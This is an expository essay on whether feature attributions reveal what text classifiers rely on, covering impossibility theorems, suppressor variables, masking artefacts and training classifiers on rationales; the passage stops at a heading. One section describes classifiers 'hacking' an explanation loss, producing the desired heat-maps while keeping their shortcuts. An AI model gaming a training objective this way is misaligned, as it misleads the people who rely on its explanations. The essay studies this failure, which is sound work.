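Even a method that passes a control test and computes its scores exactly can leave open what the classifier would do if a word changed. Two words are enough to show this. Let a be 1 if a review contains "wonderful" and 0 if it doesn't, and let b be 1 if it contains "Spielberg" and 0 if it doesn't. The baseline is a review with neither word. Consider three classifiers:

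- The "or" model outputs 1 if the review contains at least one of the words.
- The "average" model outputs (a + b)/2.
- The "and" model outputs 1 only if the review contains both.

All three output 0 for a review with neither word and 1 for a review with both. In a review with both, the Shapley value of "Spielberg" is the average of what the name adds when it joins first and what it adds when "wonderful" is already there:

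"or": ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½

"average": ½(½ − 0) + ½(1 − ½) = ½

"and": ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = ½.

The scores must add up to 1, so "wonderful" also gets ½ in every model. The heat-maps are identical, but the models behave differently when a word is missing.

| | "Or" | "Average" | "And" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of each word | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fall in output when "Spielberg" goes | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
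| Output with only "Spielberg" | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Output with only "wonderful" | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The models also make different mistakes. The "or" model wrongly classifies a review as positive if it mentions Spielberg but doesn't praise the film. The "and" model classifies that review correctly, but fails to classify a review as positive if it calls an unknown director's film wonderful, which the "or" model gets right. The "average" model scores both reviews midway between positive and negative. A developer can't tell from a 50% attribution share for "Spielberg" which of these problems needs fixing.

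The Shapley value doesn't show the difference because it averages the effect of removing the name from the full review and the effect of adding it to an empty one. These effects are 0 and 1 for the "or" model and 1 and 0 for the "and" model, so the average is 1/2 for both.

Many other methods give the same result. The two words are interchangeable in all three models, so any method that satisfies completeness and gives interchangeable words equal scores must give each word ½. Integrated gradients does this if the network computes "and" as ab and "or" as a + b − ab, and LIME does if it weights all four versions of the review equally. Word deletion distinguishes the models, with scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, but it gives both words zero in the "or" model, as with "excellent and marvelous".

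Choosing different reviews helps more than choosing a different attribution method. In a review with the name and no praise, the name's Shapley value is 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on the model. But with only one word to score, computing this value amounts to running the classifier with and without the name. Such reviews are also rare if the name usually appears with praise.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) treat the problem more generally in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, calling an explanation informative if it narrows down the set of functions the model might be computing. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative about decision trees, of which the "or" and "and" models are tiny examples. Gradients are uninformative about differentiable functions, and so are counterfactual explanations, which give a nearby input with a different prediction. All of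 these can become informative if the tester already knows the model belongs to a more restricted class.

### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves a stronger result about what a tester can infer from attributions. The tester wants to decide between two hypotheses about a model's behaviour near one input. For example, the output either stays the same when feature j changes slightly, or changes by at least some fixed amount. The tester applies a rule to the attributions to choose between "relies" and "does not rely".

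The rule's sensitivity is its chance of answering "relies" for a model that does rely on the feature, and its specificity is its chance of answering "does not rely" for a model that doesn't. Both refer to the worst case over all models in the class. Someone who ignores the attributions and answers "relies" with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p, which add up to 1. According to the theorem, no rule based on the attributions can achieve a higher sum, under three assumptions:

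1. The method satisfies completeness, with the average output over the baseline as the starting point.
2. The method is linear. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score of its own function.
3. The model class is rich enough to include models that behave in one way near the input and in another way farther off, and the baseline lies at least partly in that farther region.

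SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy the first two assumptions, and neural networks easily satisfy the third.

A model with a single input x between 0 and 10 illustrates the proof. The baseline is uniform over that range, and the tester wants to explain the output at x = 2. Completeness alone determines the score, which is the output at x = 2 minus the average output over that range.

- A model that always outputs 0 gets a score of 0.
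- A zigzag model starts at 0, falls to −1 at x = 1, climbs to 1 at x = 3, returns to 0 at x = 4 and stays there. It outputs 0 at x = 2 and averages 0, so its score is also 0, although its output changes as fast as x does around that point.
- A late-rising model outputs 0 up to x = 5 and then climbs steadily to 5 at x = 10. Its average is 1.25, so its score is −1.25, although nothing happens anywhere near x = 2.

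A model can therefore rely on a feature that scores zero, or not rely on one with a large score. Linearity extends this to models with many features. Any model can be modified by adding a multiple of the late-rising function, applied to feature j alone. This leaves the model's behaviour near the input unchanged but shifts feature j's score by −1.25 times the multiple, which can be any number. Doing this for every feature can give the same scores to a model that relies on feature j and to one that doesn't. If the tester's rule outputs "relies" with probability p for those scores, its sensitivity is at most p and its specificity at most 1 − p.

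The theorem assumes continuous inputs, so the three review classifiers are only an analogy. A word is either in the text or not, so there is no distant region where the output could rise late. With a single word, completeness would make the word's score equal the effect of removing it. The review classifiers instead get identical scores because the two words interact. Neural networks do receive continuous embeddings, but a tester asking about real words cares about only a few isolated points among them.

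### What the theorems leave open

For sufficiently simple models, attributions can show whether the classifier relies on a word. In a linear classifier, dividing a word's attribution score by the difference between its input value and its baseline value gives the word's weight, which determines how any change to the input value affects the output.

The theorem also does not apply to methods that violate one of its assumptions. A plain gradient does not satisfy completeness, but it describes only infinitesimally small changes, and replacing a word is a much larger change. *Prospector Heads* (2024) cites the theorems to justify designing an attribution method whose token scores need not add up to the prediction. Such a method still needs its own evidence that it is accurate.

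Another option is to score groups of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) contrasts its theorems with those of Bilodeau and colleagues, which depend on complex models. It shows that single-feature scores can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that group scores can succeed. Scoring the pair separately would distinguish the three review classifiers. The "and" model gives 0 to each word and 1 to the pair, the "average" model gives ½ to each word and 0 to the pair, and the "or" model gives 1 to each word and −1 to the pair, because the second word adds nothing. The number of groups makes this difficult, since even a 20-word review has 190 pairs, plus larger groups.

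The theorems also don't apply to a tester who queries the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question concretely and then evaluating the model repeatedly on changed inputs, which can work better than many elaborate attribution methods. For the review classifiers, running the model once on the review without "Spielberg" is enough to tell which of the three the tester has.

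### How much a counterexample proves

The theorems concern the worst case. They show that attributions will mislead a tester about some models, but not how often a classifier trained on real reviews resembles those models. The accompanying experiments use tables and images, not text.

Mindful Modeler's newsletter essay *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* defends continued use of these methods in general, without discussing the theorems. It argues that a scenario in which an interpretation method misleads is no reason to stop using it, and compares this to its author getting an electric shock from a toaster but still thinking that toasters do more good than harm. The essay adds that different methods usually gave a coherent picture of a model in the author's own work, and that SHAP values for linear models are what one would expect. The author admits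 that this experience is anecdotal and that measuring the net benefit would take a representative sample of real applications, which nobody has.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) apply a stricter standard in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, where they hold that a single counterexample is enough to disprove a theory. They extend earlier counterexamples, which used only yes-or-no features and labels, to classifiers with other kinds of features and more than two classes.

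Both positions are reasonable for different purposes. A developer looking for shortcuts can tolerate a method that sometimes misleads, because a false lead wastes only a little time. Someone who uses attributions to certify that a classifier relies on causal words needs a reason to believe that they are not misleading for that classifier, and the method's usefulness elsewhere is not such a reason. Agreement between methods adds little support, because methods that share completeness and symmetry would agree perfectly on all three review classifiers.

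Some evidence from language models suggests that low attribution scores are harder to interpret than high ones. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compares integrated gradients with the measured effect of editing individual tokens in responses from two models, Gemma-4-E4B-it and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. On ten randomly selected responses, the correlation was lower when the comparison covered every token. The paper's suggested explanation is that most tokens have low scores, so noise affects their order more. This matters when checking for causal words because the claim that a classifier ignores "Spielberg" depends on a low score.

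### Masked texts unlike the training data

In the "or" model, "Spielberg" gets its whole score from one run of the classifier, on a text that contains the name but not "wonderful". A method that creates this text by masking might give the classifier only the fragment "film from Spielberg". Suppose the classifier outputs 1 for this fragment but correctly outputs 0 for every real review that mentions Spielberg without praising the film. The name then makes no difference in any real review, but its Shapley value is still ½.

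Ordinary training does little to prevent this, because it corrects the classifier only on texts in the training set. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between attributions that disagree with the effect of a valid change to the input and attributions that are unreliable because the change was invalid. It proposes building attribution into training. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* uses "off-manifold failure" for what happens when a method has to extrapolate beyond the kind of data the model was trained on.

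SHAP requires a lot of extrapolation. A 20-word review has 1,048,576 subsets, of which only 21 contain at least 19 of the words. The Shapley value averages over every order in which the words can be added, and in half of these orders, the word being scored is added while more than half of the other words are still missing. A large part of its score therefore reflects how the classifier handles fragments.

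Masking can also exaggerate differences between classifiers. Suppose every review that mentions Meryl Streep gives her full name. A classifier that uses only "Meryl" and one that uses only "Streep" would then give the same output for every review. SHAP would put all the credit for the actress on her first name in one classifier and on her surname in the other. If the tester's list of spurious words contains only surnames, only the classifier that uses "Streep" would appear to have a shortcut.

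Direct queries have the same weakness if the tester simply deletes words. The altered text needs to be a plausible input for the classifier.

### Words that cancel noise

Suppressor variables are a further problem, even when the texts are natural and the scores describe the model's arithmetic perfectly. A suppressor variable is a feature that has no statistical relation to the label but improves predictions by cancelling noise in another feature. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give a medical example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model uses age to correct the reading, so age gets a weight although age alone does not help predict the disease.

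Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse the simplest linear case. Let z be the label, which is +1 or −1, and let η be noise that is independent of it. The model receives

x₁ = z + η and x₂ = η.

With weights of 1 and −1, the output is x₁ − x₂ = z, which is always correct. x₂ alone could not predict the label better than chance.

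In an invented example, z is a reviewer's opinion of a film and η is how effusive the reviewer is about everything. The strength of the praise, x₁, reflects both, while the number of exclamation marks relative to the average, x₂, reflects only effusiveness. If both features average zero, SHAP gives them scores of x₁ and −x₂.

| Reviewer who liked the film | Praise (x₁) | Exclamation marks (x₂) | Score of praise | Score of exclamation marks | Output |
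|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effusive, η = 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | −3 | 1 |
| Reserved, η = −3 | −2 | −3 | −2 | 3 | 1 |

Exclamation marks have an attribution share of 43% for the effusive reviewer and 60% for the reserved reviewer, whose praise appears to count against a positive label. Exclamation marks are not correlated with either label, so they are not a spurious feature, and a classifier that ignored them would make more mistakes. But a tester who saw these attributions could easily conclude that the classifier has learned a shortcut.

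Ranking the features and keeping only the top ones does not solve this. In the more general case, x₁ and x₂ contain noise with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, and the best linear classifier has weights in the ratio

w₂/w₁ = −c s₁/s₂.

In one illustration, Wilming and colleagues use c = 0.8, s₁² = 0.8 and s₂² = 0.5. The ratio is then about −1.01, so the suppressor has about as much weight as the feature that carries all the information. Some other values make its weight more than twice as large. Gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP all give the suppressor a nonzero score. Deletion tests of faithfulness then appear to confirm the scores, because removing x₂ leaves the noise in x₁ and increases the error. An earlier benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), found experimentally that many popular methods perform poorly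 in this situation.

Whether the scores are wrong depends on what the tester wants to know. Wilming and colleagues adopt a definition under which a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the label, and by that standard a score for exclamation marks is a false positive. As a measure of reliance, the score is correct, because deleting only the exclamation marks changes the output. But if the same person had been in a more reserved mood, the review would have had fewer exclamation marks and weaker praise, and the output would have stayed the same. Haufe and colleagues use a similar example to question what it means for a model to "use" a feature. They also point out that in hiring, a nonzero weight on a protected attribute such as sex may mean that the model is exploiting the attribute or removing its influence from other features. The same ambiguity could arise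 for the names of ethnic groups in a toxicity classifier.

Some methods do give the suppressor a score of zero. The simplest, Pattern, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the example, x₂ has no covariance with z, so its score is zero. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the idea to non-linear models with PatternLocal, which converts the weights of a local linear approximation, such as LIME, in a similar way. PatternLocal produced fewer false positives than other methods on the XAI-TRIS benchmark.

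However, this remedy can assign importance to words the classifier doesn't use. If Spielberg's films usually get praise, his name has a positive covariance with the output of a classifier that uses only the praise. Pattern would therefore assign importance to "Spielberg" even if the classifier ignored it, much as one variant of Shapley values assigned importance to body mass index in a model that never received it. A tester who wants to know how the model responds to a word should use a method based on the model's responses, and treat a high score on a non-causal word as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a shortcut. It is unclear how common suppressors are in text classifiers, since the worked cases come mostly from medicine, images and artificial data.

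### Agreement with rationales and recoverable circuits

In *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare agreement with human rationales against a test of a model's internal workings. They trained classifiers to recognise biased news sentences, using 2,762 sentences, half of them biased. Trained annotators had marked the words responsible for the bias, an average of 1.72 tokens per biased sentence. The classifiers were BERT and RoBERTa in two sizes, each trained both in the ordinary way and with an extra loss that steers attention toward the marked words.

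To measure plausibility, they computed the AUC between the rationales and three kinds of attention-based score. To examine the internal workings, they masked the marked words and then restored the original activity of a few attention heads, the units in each layer that compute attention weights. These heads form the candidate circuit. The full model predicts different probabilities for biased and unbiased sentences, and retention is the fraction of that gap that the circuit reproduces. The table gives the best of the three AUCs and the retention of a 30-head circuit.

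| Model | Training | Best AUC | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Ordinary | 0.583 | 0.57 |
| BERT-base | Attention loss | 0.566 | 0.57 |
| BERT-large | Ordinary | 0.621 | 0.92 |
| BERT-large | Attention loss | 0.535 | 0.41 |
| RoBERTa-base | Ordinary | 0.687 | 0.29 |
| RoBERTa-base | Attention loss | 0.674 | 0.49 |
| RoBERTa-large | Ordinary | 0.620 | 0.07 |
| RoBERTa-large | Attention loss | 0.661 | 0.03 |

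Models that agreed more with the rationales did not consistently have higher retention. The model with the best AUC had a retention of only 0.29, and the rank correlation over all eight rows is −0.31, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few models. The attention loss lowered the best AUC in three of the four models and clearly raised retention in only one.

The result fits the theoretical reasons for distinguishing plausibility from faithfulness, but it is weak evidence on its own. All the AUC values are fairly close to chance, and none of the attributions came from SHAP, LIME or integrated gradients. The highest retention, 0.92, comes from BERT-large, where the full model had a gap of only 0.016 and the circuit reproduced 0.015 of it. Ordinary BERT-base had a gap of 0.306. The circuit test also relies on masked sentences, which may be unlike anything in the training data.

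Retention doesn't directly measure reliance on the marked words either, because it also depends on how far the model concentrates its processing in a few heads. Thirty heads are about a fifth of the heads in a base model but only 8% of those in a large one. A large model that relied heavily on the marked words but spread that processing over a hundred heads would still have low retention.

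## What happens when a classifier is trained to produce the desired attributions

Chen and colleagues added an attention loss to their media-bias classifiers. This is a form of explanation regularisation, which trains a classifier to give both the right label and the desired attributions. Such training may not make a classifier rely on causal words, though it looks like a direct way to do so, because the classifier can learn to produce the desired heat-map without changing what it relies on. Its attributions are then weaker evidence of what it relies on than they were before.

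### The explanation loss

Each training example consists of a text, its label and a human rationale. Training minimises

L = L_cls + λ L_expl.

The classification loss L_cls is the cross-entropy, −ln p averaged over the texts, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The explanation loss L_expl measures how far the attributions, computed during training for the current prediction, are from the rationale. λ sets the weight of L_expl.

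Ferreira and colleagues measure the distance by mean absolute error. Attention weights add up to 1, so for attention they rescale the rationale to add up to 1. If two words of a ten-word review are in the rationale, the target is 0.5 for each of them and 0 for the other eight. A classifier with attention of 0.2 on each rationale word and 0.075 on each of the others has an explanation loss of (2 × 0.3 + 8 × 0.075)/10 = 0.12.

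The attributions and their gradient have to be recomputed at every training step, so the attribution method must be differentiable and fast to compute. Attention and simple gradients therefore suit this training better than LIME or SHAP. Once trained, the classifier can label new texts without rationales.

Researchers expected this training to help most on new domains. When "wonderful" and "Spielberg" both predict good reviews, the labels alone don't teach a classifier to prefer either word, but the rationale does. "Wonderful" is also praise in a restaurant review, so a classifier that uses it should lose less accuracy there. Several studies did report better accuracy outside the training domain and attributions closer to the rationales. But as Ferreira and colleagues point out, those studies measured attributions with the same method used in the training objective.

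### Guiding one method and checking with others

Ferreira and colleagues tested whether the classifiers had changed in any deeper way by guiding one attribution method and scoring the result with others. They trained BigBird-RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer that accepts long texts, on the 6,920 film-review sentences of SST-2. The rationales came from existing sentiment ratings of the phrases in each sentence. They guided top-layer attention, attention rollout or input times gradient, and used ALTI and two versions of DecompX only for scoring. DecompX splits every internal vector into the parts contributed by each input token and follows those parts through the whole network. One version stops before the final classification layer, and the other includes it.

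The table gives AUC against the rationales on held-out sentences, averaged over 15 seeds. Joint training minimises the sum of the two losses. Constrained training forces the explanation loss close to the lowest value it can reach.

| Training | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Input times gradient | ALTI | DecompX | DecompX with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 58.5 |
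| Joint, attention guided | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 57.8 | 58.4 |
| Joint, rollout guided | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Joint, input times gradient guided | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 57.6 | 58.0 |
| Constrained, attention guided | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 56.8 | 57.6 |
| Constrained, rollout guided | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 81.3 | 76.9 |
| Constrained, input times gradient guided | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 64.8 | 61.3 |

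Guiding attention in joint training raised attention's AUC by 43 points but left the AUC of both versions of DecompX unchanged. A paper that reported only attention's AUC would seem to show that training had made the classifier rely on the rationale. ALTI's AUC rose by 5.5 points, probably in part because its calculation includes the top layer's attention. Layer by layer, the attributions for the attention-guided classifiers became more plausible only at the top. For every method except the guided one, the rank correlation between attributions for attention-guided and ordinary classifiers was about the same as between two ordinary classifiers trained with different seeds.

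Accuracy improved somewhat. The next table gives F1, averaged over the two labels, on sentences like the training data and on four sets of reviews from other sources.

| Training | SST-2 | Full-length film reviews | Yelp | IMDB | Amazon film and TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4 | 91.0 | 94.4 | 91.2 | 83.9 |
| Joint, attention guided | 94.3 | 93.1 | 95.1 | 91.9 | 84.1 |
| Joint, rollout guided | 94.1 | 92.7 | 94.8 | 91.9 | 84.2 |
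| Joint, input times gradient guided | 94.1 | 91.1 | 94.7 | 91.3 | 84.3 |
| Constrained, attention guided | 94.5 | 90.6 | 94.5 | 90.7 | 83.4 |
| Constrained, rollout guided | 91.1 | 89.6 | 92.4 | 89.2 | 81.4 |
| Constrained, input times gradient guided | 91.6 | 75.8 | 89.0 | 83.4 | 80.0 |

The largest gain from guiding attention was 2.1 points, on full-length film reviews. Much of it came from fewer bad runs, since the standard deviation across seeds fell from 4.4 to 2.4. Guiding rollout brought nearly the same gains, although rollout's own AUC rose by less than one point. Those gains therefore did not come from more plausible attributions. The explanation loss may instead act as a mild general regulariser. The training settings may also explain the gains, because each method used its own best learning rate and number of epochs, and the guided methods had λ to tune as well.

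### How a model can satisfy the loss in one layer

Attention guidance can fail because each position in the top layer already combines information from many words. In an invented example, the top layer multiplies a number at each position by the attention there and adds up the results. The rationale for the review is the word "wonderful".

| | Ordinary model | Guided model |
|---|---|---|
| Number at "wonderful" | 3.0 | 2.1 |
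| Number at "Spielberg" | 1.2 | 0 |
| Attention on "wonderful" | 50% | 100% |
| Attention on "Spielberg" | 50% | 0% |
| Output | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Output with an unknown director's name | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In the guided model, a lower layer moves the contribution of "Spielberg" (0.6) to the position of "wonderful" and adds it to that word's own contribution (1.5). The top layer then puts all its attention on "wonderful", which satisfies the explanation loss perfectly. Replacing "Spielberg" still lowers the output by 0.6.

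A transformer has a second way to do this. The position that feeds the classifier carries its own vector past the attention step, so the lower layers can determine the label at that position before the top layer assigns any attention. Ferreira and colleagues describe the model as "hacking" the explanation loss. This requires no intent, because training makes whatever change most easily reduces the total loss, and rearranging one layer is easier than learning a different way to classify.

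Rollout is harder to satisfy in this way because it multiplies the attention from every layer, so moving information from "Spielberg" to "wonderful" in the lower layers shows up in the product. But a network could in principle still pass a lot of information through a small attention weight. DecompX follows the vectors themselves, so it is a useful check on rollout.

### Forcing the whole network to comply

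Joint training with guided rollout hardly changed the rollout attributions. The classifiers with the lowest classification loss had barely reduced the explanation loss, which stayed at 0.064 when 0.032 was attainable. For attention, the gap was much smaller (0.040 against 0.030). Ferreira and colleagues therefore trained classifiers on the explanation loss alone to find out how low it could go, then minimised the classification loss while constraining the explanation loss to stay near that level.

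When attention was guided, this raised its AUC further, to 87.6, and again left DecompX's unchanged. When rollout was guided, AUC rose for every method, including DecompX (from 57.5 to 81.3), and the change reached all the layers. This is the best evidence in the study that training can shift a classifier's computation toward the rationale. But F1 fell by 1.4 to 3.3 points on every test set. Constraining input times gradient hurt performance more, and only about one run in three satisfied both losses, so more runs were needed to collect 15 that did.

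Forcing a classifier to meet the attribution target in these experiments lowered its accuracy, and the classifiers that came closest to the target did not generalise better. These results do not show that relying on causal words makes a classifier worse, because the target is much stricter than that. The target requires equal attribution on every rationale word and none anywhere else, even though "superb" should probably count for more than "decent". The loss also pushes attribution to zero on causal words outside the rationale, such as "dull" in a positive review. Plausibility could not be used to pick out a good run either, since neither a classifier's AUC on the training domain nor its AUC on the new domain predicted its F1 on the new domain.

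Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge that their study covers only one pretrained model and one task. They think it unlikely that other tasks would behave differently, but they tested none. ALTI and DecompX need too much memory or time for full-length reviews, so outside the training domain the researchers checked them only on 50 short Yelp reviews. On those reviews, guiding attention in joint training raised attention's AUC from 51.9 to 69.7, while DecompX's AUC went from 60.3 to 59.3. Constraining rollout raised DecompX's AUC to 67.9, a much smaller gain than on the film-review sentences.

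### One trained head in a hate-speech classifier

In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) trained BERT to label social media posts as normal, offensive or hate speech. They applied the explanation loss to only one of the model's 144 attention heads, located in layer 8, and used the same head to explain the predictions.

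Eilertsen and colleagues report IoU F1, which counts an explanation as a match when it overlaps the rationale by more than half. As the weight of the explanation loss rose from 0 to 100, IoU F1 rose from 0.019 to 0.572, reaching 0.397 at a weight of only 0.05. Classification F1 stayed between 0.67 and 0.69 throughout. They conclude that the classifier learns to focus on the same evidence as the annotators, but the figures are equally consistent with one head learning to reproduce the annotators' rationales while the other 143 work as before. The method worked about as well with any head in layers 6 to 11. They take this as a sign of robustness, but it may only mean that almost any head can learn the pattern.

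Their AUC for separating toxic from normal posts among those that mention an identity group bears more directly on shortcuts. If the training had made the classifier rely less on the names of groups, this AUC should have gone up, but it stayed between 0.711 and 0.722 at every weight. In one hate-speech post that likened refugees to rabid foxes, the trained head highlighted the words of the metaphor, as the annotators had. The predicted probability of hate speech rose from 7% to 39%, but the classifier still labelled the post offensive rather than hate speech.

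Their results table has no held-back attribution method for this classifier, but it has one for older models by the dataset's makers, and the pattern resembles the one in Ferreira and colleagues' study. Training a recurrent network's attention on the rationales raised the attention's agreement with them from 0.643 to 0.841, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. Agreement for the same network's LIME scores rose only from 0.650 to 0.685.

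Results from networks without transformer layers are a further reason to distrust a score from the trained attention. Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, trained the attention of LSTM classifiers on three tasks. In one variant, the target was a rule that favours nouns, verbs and adjectives, weighted by how often annotators had highlighted each word, instead of a human rationale. On restaurant reviews, the attention became as plausible as the rule, and more plausible than attention trained on the rationales. Such a score reflects how good the target is, and shows only that the attention can copy it.

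Nguyen and colleagues found that training on rationales mostly preserved classification scores but lowered them in natural language inference. They attribute this drop to the annotation instructions, under which annotators did not highlight words that the two sentences share. A classifier needs those words to determine whether one sentence follows from the other. Plausible attention was also harder to obtain with three or five LSTM layers than with one, probably because deeper layers mix the words more thoroughly. That mixing makes the attention on a position less informative about the word there.

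### The case for real gains

Explanation regularisation may still improve some classifiers. The most favourable recent evidence on text comes from *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025), which trained last-layer attention on rationales in four language models and 14 versions of six tasks, with three seeds each. In one task, a classifier learns to detect whether a sentence contains an argument about a topic such as the minimum wage, and is then tested on new topics. Ordinary classifiers tend to learn the vocabulary of the training topics. Training attention on rationales multiplied BERT's F1 on new topics by 1.14, from 0.69 to about 0.79, close to its score of 0.81 on familiar topics. It also multiplied ModernBERT's F1 on hate speech by 1.22.

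These are larger gains than any in Ferreira and colleagues' tables, and the first is what the theory predicts. Across the whole study, though, only 10 of the 56 combinations of model and task improved consistently by Kamp and colleagues' criterion, a confidence interval wholly above the baseline. Six got worse by the same criterion. On the new argument topics, the other three models scored slightly lower with guidance than without it, though the differences were within the noise. ModernBERT's F1 was 0.50 without guidance, and the guided model still scored below an ordinary BERT.

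Guidance may have helped BERT more than the other models on new topics because BERT had more performance to recover. Ordinary BERT lost 11.6 points of F1 when the topics changed, while the other three lost between 0.3 and 3.1. Guidance can recover only the performance a model loses by relying on a shortcut.

Kamp and colleagues' sufficiency scores do not support the idea that the classifiers improved because they relied more on the human rationales. Sufficiency is computed by keeping only the words of the rationale. If guidance had increased reliance on those words, the scores should have moved closer to zero. In BERT and Pythia, the two models for which they report this comparison, the average scores moved farther from zero, varied more between tasks, or both. Sufficiency does, however, have the usual weakness of deletion tests.

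The older hate-speech models show a similar split between performance and attribution. Training BERT's attention on rationales raised the AUC on posts that mention identity groups from 0.762 to 0.807, a worthwhile improvement. Yet the model's LIME scores and attention both agreed slightly less with the rationales than those of the model without this training. A developer who only wants a better classifier may reasonably accept the gain without explaining it, but someone who wants to claim that the model relies on causal words has to explain it.

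### Evidence from images with planted shortcuts

Experiments on images can separate the two questions more cleanly, because the experimenter can show a model either the object or the shortcut on its own. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and trained models to name the item of clothing. As a shortcut, they added a coloured square in the corner, a type of background, or a tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the correct label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images and was random in the main test images.

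Two of the training objectives constrain attributions, one by penalising gradients outside the object and the other by matching the gradient map to the object's outline. Two more change the input. One trains the model to identify the object when its surroundings are blank, and the other trains it to make low-confidence predictions when the object is covered.

To measure reliance, they used foreground preference:

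Φ = accuracy on the object alone − accuracy on the shortcut alone.

A model that correctly names 60% of objects on a blank background, and gives the matching label for 90% of coloured squares with no object, has a foreground preference of −30 points. If training changes these accuracies to 75% and 40%, the preference becomes +35. The preference can also rise because the model gets worse at using the shortcut, even if it gets no better at recognising objects, so the two accuracies need to be reported separately. Unlike an attribution share, foreground preference is calculated entirely from the model's answers.

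The objectives that constrain attributions raised the share of attribution on the object by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training on the object alone raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average and increased foreground preference most reliably, but changed the heat-maps only modestly. So the objectives that most improved the explanations improved the behaviour less than training on the object alone did. Dembinsky and colleagues relate this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once people optimise it.

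Training on altered inputs worked best for squares and backgrounds, which can be removed without changing the object. It did little against the tint, which also covers the object. It brought no notable gain when the training data had no shortcut, which is consistent with the argument results for models that had little to lose. All the accuracy gains are somewhat optimistic because Dembinsky and colleagues chose λ by accuracy on the same test images, but this favours both kinds of objective.

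The images are artificial, and words lack the clear outline of a shirt in a photograph. The closest equivalent in text is training on rationales alone or on counterfactual texts. This would probably work for a name like "Spielberg", which an editor can replace, and less well for a shortcut spread over the whole text, such as writing style. Dembinsky and colleagues also acknowledge that constraining attributions can help when the target reflects the true causes of the label rather than only an annotator's opinion.

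### What a held-back method adds

Attributions used in training a classifier are not independent evidence of what it relies on. If the classifier was trained on top-layer attention, a high score for top-layer attention shows only that the optimisation worked. The same applies to an attribution method used only to choose λ or the stopping epoch, because the developer has then selected the classifier for scoring well under that method.

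A held-back method, one not used in training or selection, rules out the simplest failure, in which only the trained scores change. The check is more informative the more that method differs from the guided one. When Dembinsky and colleagues trained on gradients, the improvement carried over well to integrated gradients and another gradient method, but only weakly to LIME, SHAP and a method that covers parts of the image. ALTI and rollout combine the layers in a similar way, and in the constrained rollout experiment ALTI came within about a point of rollout, while DecompX and input times gradient rose less. A tester who has trained on attention should therefore check with a method that does not use attention weights, and one who has trained on gradients should check with a method that runs the classifier on altered texts.

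Even a large rise in a held-back method doesn't prove that the method itself is faithful. Ferreira and colleagues tested the faithfulness of their methods by deletion, and ALTI and DecompX did best, but they ran that test on ordinary classifiers. Training on an explanation loss may change a network in ways that make a previously good method less accurate. One way to check is to repeat the planted-shortcut test on a classifier trained with the same explanation loss, with the shortcut left out of the rationales.

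Training can also change a classifier's attributions more than its behaviour. In one of the image experiments, a square matched the label in 95% of training images. Combining all four objectives improved accuracy, foreground preference and the heat-maps, but the heat-maps became less faithful by a deletion test. Dembinsky and colleagues interpret this to mean that the explanations had shifted toward the object more than the model had. A tester who used the heat-maps to estimate how much the model had changed would have overestimated the change.

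A held-back score that stays flat is not conclusive either. Suppose a sentence has 25 words, 11 of them in the rationale, and training moves "Spielberg" from the top of the attribution ranking to the bottom. This raises the sentence's AUC by 1/14, or about 7 points. If 5% of the test sentences mention him, the average AUC rises by less than 0.4 points, which is easy to miss among differences between seeds. DecompX's average stayed flat in the attention-guided classifiers, which is good evidence that they did not shift toward the rationale as a whole, but they could still have stopped using a single shortcut. To check one name, the tester has to look at its scores in the sentences that contain it.

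## Testing reliance by changing the text

Looking up one name's attribution scores still requires trusting the attribution method. A tester can avoid attribution by controlling the classifier's input and recording its output. Accuracy on selected groups of texts is the weakest evidence of this kind. The output for a text that contains only the suspected cue is stronger evidence. Comparing the outputs for each text and a minimally edited copy is stronger still, because the edit changes one feature and keeps the rest, as the definition of reliance requires.

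### Accuracy by group and on challenge sets

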